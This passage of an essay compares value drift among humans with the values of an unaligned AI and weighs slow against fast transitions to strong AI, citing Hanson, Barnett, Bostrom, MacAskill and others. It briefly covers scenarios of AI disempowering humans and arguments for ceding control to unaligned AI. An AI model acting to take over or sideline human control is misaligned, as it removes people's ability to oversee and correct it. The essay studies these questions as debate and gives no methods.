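Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the ancient Greeks would object to the modern world once they had thought about it. We can't ask them, and their answer might vary from one value to another. Aristotle might change his mind about slavery but still think it disgraceful that so few of us take part in governing our cities.

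Carlsmith remains uneasy about trying to control future people's values, partly because of one of the main arguments for fearing AI. According to that argument, even a small error in an AI's values could be disastrous, because a powerful agent pursuing one set of goals as hard as it can will sacrifice anything those goals leave out. But two people's values can also differ slightly, even after long reflection. If one of them could rebuild whole galaxies to suit herself, the other might find the result almost worthless. Some of the danger therefore comes from giving any one set of values so much power, whether those values belong to a human or an AI.

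Hanson is no longer relaxed about human drift. The essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as seeing his own culture as "broken" and feeling "very betrayed and adrift". In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will make AI cultures compete hard enough to end the drift. He thinks this could fail if people shielded AI systems from the market out of love, or forced them to follow human culture out of fear. A commenter objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut humans out. Competition favours whatever helps a culture survive and spread, which might exclude most of what Carlsmith wants to protect.

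### What might make humans different

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a simple model to explain why he would rather keep human values than take his chances with an AI's. Suppose there are a million possible values. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, and gives each equal weight, so yours gets a thousandth of the total. An unaligned AI holds *S* values picked at random from the million and also weights them equally. The expected weight on yours is the chance that the AI holds it, multiplied by its share if so:

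$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

By your standards, human control is then a thousand times better. Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make Shah fear the next generation of humans. Shah said he did worry about them, but less, because he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

Extending the model shows that their disagreement depends on whether anything limits the values humans can adopt, which affects the long-run result more than the speed of change does. If each generation swaps a random tenth of its values for new ones drawn from the full million, then after 66 generations the expected human weight on your value is only about twice the AI's. At 25 years per generation, that would take 1,650 years, or 33 years if change became fifty times faster. But if human nature limits the new draws to 10,000 of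 the million, including yours, the expected weight can never fall below one in 10,000, so humans remain at least a hundred times better than the AI however long they drift.

Biology is the most obvious limit on how far human values can change. Nearly everyone feels pain, wants company and cares about their children, and Garfinkel thinks this gives humans a strong bias towards certain values that AI wouldn't need to share. But biology leaves many other values open. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the account of gradual disempowerment, describes finding large crosses on mountain tops in the Alps. Our biology explains why climbers want food and warmth, but it's hard to see why it would make anyone want a cross on a mountain top.

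If people could edit their own biology, this limit would last only as long as they chose to keep it. Hanson expects genetic engineering to widen the range of human values, and he expects direct changes to the brains of ems to widen it further. Even cautious edits could add up over generations.

A common starting point might also keep human values similar. Miriam's grandchildren will learn their first values from people who learned theirs from people like her. Current AI models partly share this starting point, because developers train them on human writing. Barnett therefore expects even unaligned AI to share many of our moral concepts, though he accepts that an AI could understand those concepts without caring about them.

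People disagree about how well a starting point predicts later values. In a discussion of Hanson's 2025 essay, Falk Lieder argued that our taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gave us rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and new foods can trigger them. Developers might foresee similar errors in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism that way. The first people to edit themselves would still share ordinary human values as a starting point, but each later generation would start from wherever the previous one had finished.

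Human change might also be slower. Hanson sees no reason to care about clock time rather than how much happens to the beings involved. If digital minds thought a hundred times faster than we do, they could have a century of debate in a year. This may be enough for them, but Miriam's son couldn't take part in a debate that ended before he understood the question. Editing embryos would preserve some of the protection that slower change gives, because the children would still have to grow up, but editing adults or copying digital minds would not.

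The last difference is that people with different values often have continuing relationships. Children who reject their parents' religion rarely rob or kill their parents, partly because they love them and partly because the same laws protect them all. Hanson thinks AI systems could also have reasons to keep the peace, and that they would be no more likely to unite against humans than clever people are to unite against everyone else. This is a good objection to stories in which all AI systems act together. But weaker groups can lose everything to stronger groups that compete with each other, as many peoples did to rival European empires.

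If people could edit their brains, their relationships would survive only if they left the underlying feelings alone. Even that might not be enough, since Miriam stopped answering her children's calls though nobody had edited her brain.

As long as human biology stays roughly as it is, change among humans looks like a lesser worry than AI with different values, though not a small one. That conclusion becomes much less secure once people can easily edit themselves. Their descendants would still have started out human and might still love their parents, but neither fact would guarantee anything about what they valued later.

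### Whose loss would it be?

People who agree on all of this might still disagree about which change would be worse, because they care about different things.

Someone who cares most about her own values should judge future beings by how far their values are from hers. By that measure, human drift and unaligned AI are the same kind of loss, and AI is worse only if its values end up further from hers. Miriam at forty might even prefer an AI that loved hymns and honest work to a world full of people like herself at fifty.

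Someone who cares most about people alive today will mainly want them to live and prosper. Barnett (2024) is quite sympathetic to this view in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He thinks it would be terrible if AI killed everyone, but not far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades, as they otherwise will. On this view, what people value in 2300 hardly matters, but the powerful descendants Hanson describes would be a serious threat if they arrived soon enough to take Miriam's savings.

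Others care about the human species itself. They could accept descendants with strange values more easily than machines with familiar ones. Barnett considers this preference arbitrary. In *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and seeing whether they still sound reasonable. The comparison isn't quite fair, because North Americans share their biology with everyone else, and biology is one of the main differences between humans and AI. A commenter on Barnett's earlier post also pointed out that many people simply prefer humans, and a person doesn't need an impartial reason to love her own family. The harder problem for those who value the species is that, after enough editing, it may be unclear whether our descendants still belong to it.

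A fourth view gives equal weight to any being with preferences or feelings. Barnett leans towards it when thinking about beings who don't exist yet. He argues that an AI could get real satisfaction from making paperclips, and that this is no less worthy a goal than a person's desire for a luxury watch. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, even though their last common ancestor with us was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he compares giving unaligned AI some control of the future to giving it to children who don't share all our values.

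Even someone who accepts the fourth view might want humans to stay in charge for now, so that they could find out whether AI systems have feelings, and what sort of world those systems would create, before deciding how much control to give them. Barnett replies that waiting is valuable only if humans are likely to decide well, and that few people are impartial enough to do so. He may be right, but humans who kept control could still decide to share it later, whereas they might never get it back if they gave it all to machines that turned out to feel nothing.

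## Does the prospect of value change favour a slow or a fast transition to strong AI?

A slower transition gives people time to find out whether AI systems have feelings before sharing power with them, and to see how early changes in people's values turn out before making any of them permanent. But people die during the wait, and their values can drift.

People arguing about speed often confuse three things. The first is calendar time, which determines how many people die, how many children grow up and how many elections take place before strong AI arrives. The second is how much changes for every hour people spend thinking about the changes. The third is the order of inventions, especially whether people get better tools for reflection before or after someone gets the means to lock values in.

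In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine squeezing the technological change of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. History would simply finish sooner if human thought also sped up tenfold, but they suppose that people keep thinking and arguing at their usual pace. That would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

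The order of inventions can matter more than their speed. Suppose the transition consists of 100 equal steps. AI that can enforce a charter forever arrives at step 40, and AI that can help people reason well about their values arrives at step 60. If the whole transition takes five years, the dangerous gap between the two lasts one year. If it takes fifty, the gap lasts ten. With the order reversed, people would have those ten years to reflect with better tools before anyone could make a mistake permanent. Slowing everything evenly can therefore help or harm, depending on the order, and it would be better to slow down at particular points.

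The speed of the transition can also change the order in which technologies arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computing more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. A fast transition would therefore probably bring software for persuasion and surveillance well before drugs that change people's motives.

### The same change in five years or fifty

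The imaginary country from earlier, where people become adults at 18 and die at 78, can show what else depends on how many years the change takes. It holds an election every four years and goes through the same 100 steps of change in either five years or fifty.

| | Over 5 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of change between elections | 80 | 8 |
| Elections during the transition | At least 1 | At least 12 |
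| Original adults who die before it ends | 8% | 83% |
| Steps the average original adult lives through | 96 | 58 |
| Children born at the start who grow up before it ends | None | All |

In the fast version, almost everyone who was an adult at the start would still be alive at the end, but a government that took office at step 10 would govern until step 90. In the slow version, voters could remove a bad government after eight steps, but most of the people who made the final decisions would have come of age during the transition. Miriam, who is forty when it starts, would die after 76 of the 100 steps.

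So a slow transition doesn't keep today's people in charge or preserve their values. Over fifty years, the country's values could change almost completely just through older generations dying and younger ones taking their place.

Someone might still care less about the slow version's outcome because it is further away. If Miriam discounted the future by 2% a year, she would give people fifty years from now 36% of the weight she gives people today, and people five years from now 90%. Robin Hanson has suggested that an altruist's discount rate should depend on the rate of change rather than the number of years. By that rule, Miriam would weight the two groups equally, because both are 100 steps away from her. This seems right, and it removes one reason for treating fast drift as worse than slow drift. But it doesn't affect the deaths, childhoods and elections in the table, whose numbers depend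 on how many years pass.

### What more time could buy

Katja Grace argues that it might be worth putting care ahead of speed even if there were no chance of AI killing everyone. The first systems shape the ones that follow. Grace would expect quite different futures depending on whether the first AI of roughly human ability was a copy of a human brain or a language model. Going as fast as possible means getting whichever future someone finds a way to reach first, and there is no particular reason to expect that future to be the best.

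Suppose that possible futures score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The first one scores 50 on average, while the best of five scores 83. But people gain those extra 33 points only if they can compare the five and choose. If they couldn't tell which was better, or if competition determined which one they got, waiting for five would still get them an average of 50.

A critic replied to Grace that the history of technology shows no trade-off between speed and good results. That may be true of most inventions, because people can usually fix a bad design later. Grace's argument depends on early choices about AI being unusually hard to undo. Without something close to lock-in, taking the first path would do much less harm.

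Some of the evidence people would want before an irreversible choice takes years to gather. If parents start leaving small children with AI carers, it will be about eighteen years before anyone knows what kind of adults those children become. Kiley and Vaisey needed interviews spread over four years to tell lasting changes of mind from noise. Better AI could analyse the answers in seconds, but the interviews would still take four years, and by then a five-year transition would be nearly over. People would also be less well adapted during a fast transition, since in the model by Tomašev and colleagues their values lag further behind conditions when conditions change faster.

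### Would people use the time to reflect?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to work out what future it wants. He called this the Long Reflection and suggested it might last centuries or more. MacAskill has talked of tens of thousands of years, and once of a million. He compared the reflection to thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would be like seven hours in an eighty-year life.

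Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejected the idea of a long reflection. In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take an actual world government. The reflection could also cause the drift and lock-in it was meant to avoid, because people who grew up in a static world would come to think that the world ought to be static, and a small group could keep the reflection going for ever if ending it required a strong consensus.

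Ord has since replied that neither he nor MacAskill wants to halt all change. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and people could keep inventing narrower and safer tools in the meantime. This answers Hanson's complaint about a static world better than his complaint about world government. Preventing everyone from building superintelligence for thousands of years would still take a very strong authority, even if that authority left everything else alone.

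Ord was responding to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), in which Wei Dai doubts that lack of time to think is people's main problem. Dai believes that people are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate and often treat morality as a competition for status. Someone with those faults could reflect for a century and end up more confident in a mistake. Dai hopes that humanity has somehow made moral progress over long periods despite these faults, and might continue to do so if nobody gained the power to derail it. Ord is more optimistic for much the same reason. He points to three thousand years of progress, during much of which only a tiny number of people were free to think about such things.

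More time could even make people worse at thinking if it came with economic stagnation. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world suffer for it in trade, war and engineering. Without growth, people can get richer only at one another's expense, so they have more reason to use moral arguments against each other. This is a serious objection to a reflection lasting thousands of years, but it hardly applies to a fifty-year transition, because a century of technological progress in fifty years would still be twice the usual pace.

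MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes a broader goal that he calls "viatopia", a state from which society could steer itself towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turned out to be. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions thoughtfully. A long reflection is one way to reach such a state. MacAskill thinks committing to any particular vision of the future now would be a great mistake.

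### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so building it is more like having risky surgery for a fatal illness than like playing Russian roulette. At today's rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year transition and 3.1 billion during a fifty-year one.

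In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, launching still raises life expectancy as long as

$$1400(1-x) > 40, \quad \text{so } x < 97\%.$$

Value change makes less difference to this result than one might expect. Suppose Miriam at forty considered a year lived with very different values to be worth a tenth of an ordinary year. The 1,400 years would count as 140, and she should still accept any risk below 71%. She would have reason to refuse risk-free superintelligence only if she rated such a year at less than a thirty-fifth of an ordinary one.

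But that model compares launching now with never launching, and few people who want a slower transition want to wait for ever. Waiting one more year gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom's equations imply that if launching now had a 20% chance of killing everyone, waiting another year would be worthwhile only if it lowered that risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points. In most of the versions Bostrom tries, the best delay is a few months or years. Delay is most useful after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the real system, so Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly and then deploying it slowly.

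Matthew Barnett also thinks that people alive today have good reason to want AI soon, unless they consider it very likely to kill them. He adds that ordinary generations replace one another completely, much as AI might replace humans. In the fifty-year example, 83% of the original adults are dead by the end, so most adults who favour a slow transition to keep control among people like themselves would still hand it to someone else.

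These arguments count only people who already exist, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Someone who gave future generations equal weight might accept a delay of decades for a small improvement in the values civilisation ends up with. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic called the restriction to existing people "a weird set of modeling assumptions" and complained that readers wouldn't see how much the conclusion depended on it. Someone replied that governments usually consider an even narrower group, since they care little about people in other countries. That is true, but it doesn't justify what governments do. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although Bostrom says that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

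The argument from deaths would also weaken if medicine improved first. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, a fifty-year wait would carry no more risk of death than a wait of under ten years does now. Anti-ageing drugs that arrived before strong AI would allow much more time for reflection, but they are unlikely to arrive quickly because they would have to go through clinical trials.

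### Could a delay itself lead to lock-in?

A government that wanted to stop everyone from building AI would need to monitor how people used their computers. Bostrom warns that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a short pause could become a permanent ban. Each time the pause was due to end, the people in charge might extend it. This would be most likely under a single world authority, since no competitor would be pressing it to go ahead.

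The danger depends on who pauses and for how long. A company with a lead of a few months could use it for safety tests without any new police powers, and its pause would end when a rival caught up. A national ban needs more enforcement and may push the work into the military. A worldwide ban lasting decades needs the most enforcement. The argument about concentrated power is therefore a strong objection to the Long Reflection but a very weak one to a short pause by the leading developer.

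A fast transition could concentrate power as well. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that if AI improved itself quickly enough, whoever controlled the leading project might end up with something close to a world government, even if nobody had planned it. Anyone who opposes delay because it concentrates power should check whether a fast transition would concentrate it more.

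People have also deliberately held back valuable technologies without a world government. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists examples including nuclear energy and the genetic modification of humans. Most countries have avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement. One of Grace's examples shows that caution can also do harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI is probably harder to hold back than most technologies on the list, because whoever continues developing it could gain military and commercial advantages.

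### What would change the verdict

How the two speeds compare depends heavily on what one assumes about drift and reflection. Suppose the imaginary country signs a permanent charter when its transition ends. With no elections beforehand, the charter would have a 50% chance of containing a serious mistake, and each election cuts that chance by a tenth, because voters can see what is going wrong. Meanwhile, every year brings a 1% chance that people lose some value they would have wanted to keep, and the charter then leaves it out. These numbers are invented. After *n* years and *e* elections, the chance of a good charter is

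$$(1-0.5\times 0.9^{e})\times 0.99^{n}.$$

With one election in five years or twelve in fifty, the result is 52% both times. Small changes to the assumptions break the tie.

| Assumption | Good charter after 5 years | Good charter after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 52% | 52% |
| Harmful drift is half as likely each year | 54% | 67% |
| Harmful drift is twice as likely each year | 50% | 31% |
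| Elections correct nothing | 48% | 30% |
| Harmful drift has a 10% chance in total, however long the transition takes | 50% | 77% |

The last row, on whether drift depends on time or on the amount of change, matters most. If new technology causes most harmful drift, the same 100 steps will cause about as much of it at either speed, and the slow transition is clearly better. If drift comes from steady pressures, such as companies competing for attention or generational turnover, more years mean more drift. There is evidence of both. Attitudes in Indian villages changed within two years of cable television arriving, while generational turnover continues at the same pace regardless of new technology.

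The calculation also makes the fast version look better than it is, because it ends when the country signs the charter. If strong AI arrived after five years and nobody locked anything in, people's values would go on drifting, and whoever wanted to change them would have better tools. A fast transition reduces harmful drift only if strong AI brings something that stops it. A wise AI adviser might help, but its users would have to want its warnings. Otherwise the argument relies on an early lock-in, chosen by people who have had perhaps one election to think about it.

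Drift during a slow transition would probably be less dangerous than drift after a fast one, because human biology would still limit how far people changed. That advantage would disappear if cheap tools for editing people's values arrived early.

On balance, the prospect of value change is a reason to go more slowly, especially just before irreversible choices. The best argument for speed is that people are dying, and that argument doesn't depend on whether values change. How much delay is worth those deaths depends on how much weight one gives people who don't exist yet.

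### How to slow down without freezing anything

MacAskill suggests several ways to slow what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A country well ahead of its rivals could give up part of its lead to proceed more cautiously. It could choose not to pool its companies' computers, since pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs, and it could keep people involved in important decisions. Countries could also agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. These limits are easier to check than limits on software because inspectors can see physical things such as power stations.

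The obvious difficulty with a slow transition is competition, since a country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. Cheating on an agreement to slow down also brings a bigger advantage the faster AI improves. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, three months of secret work would multiply that length by about 1.8. If progress became ten times faster, the same three months would multiply it by more than 300. An agreement would therefore be much easier to keep if countries made it before the fastest period began.

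MacAskill is nevertheless somewhat hopeful. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten the people in power in both the United States and China, so both governments have reason to prefer a slower pace. If one sped up, the other would probably find out through spying and could then respond. The country in the lead could also promise to share its gains, since a guaranteed 80% of enormous gains is better than an 80% chance of all of them. But giving one country a secure lead makes autocracy more likely, so MacAskill prefers a lead that several democracies share, or one in which power stays divided among many companies. He expects many of his proposals to turn out to be misguided.

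His other main proposal is to make early commitments explicitly temporary. Laws about who owns resources in space, or what rights AI systems have, would lapse after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renewed them. By then, about a third of the adults in the imaginary country would be new. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a modern precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

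A law that expires after 20 years would stay in force throughout a five-year transition, so the limit would be useless. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. This would tie its expiry to the pace of change, but people would still need time to decide on each renewal. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year, and a law comes up for renewal each time computers have done a fixed amount of work. If the first renewals were a year apart, they would be about eleven days apart five years later. A sensible clause would probably also guarantee voters a minimum time between renewals.

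MacAskill also worries that rivals would spend huge resources competing for influence whenever a law came up for renewal. Once everyone was content with a law, they would renew it every time, so an expiry date would make no difference.

### How much choice is left?

A fifty-year transition may no longer be realistic. In March 2025, METR found that AI could succeed half the time at software tasks that take skilled people up to about an hour. By November 2026, it could do the same for tasks that take up to 27 hours. That month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, but his median estimate for full automation is 2040, only fourteen years away.

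Reports from inside the industry conflict on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview the following month that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in its recent gains.

People's lives may change more slowly than the technology does. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, argue that people and organisations will set the pace, because they take time to change how they work. If so, a transition that was fast in the laboratory could still be fairly slow in courts, schools and hospitals. This is less reassuring about values, because a person can start talking to a new assistant on the day it comes out, even if a hospital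 needs years to reorganise around AI.

If the shorter forecasts are right, governments and companies are mostly choosing whether to add months or a few years to the transition, and at what stage. Adding one year to a five-year transition would give people 20% more time to notice mistakes, and might allow another election. At today's rate, about 62 million people would die during that year. Strong AI could have saved only some of them, because new treatments would take time to test and to reach patients.
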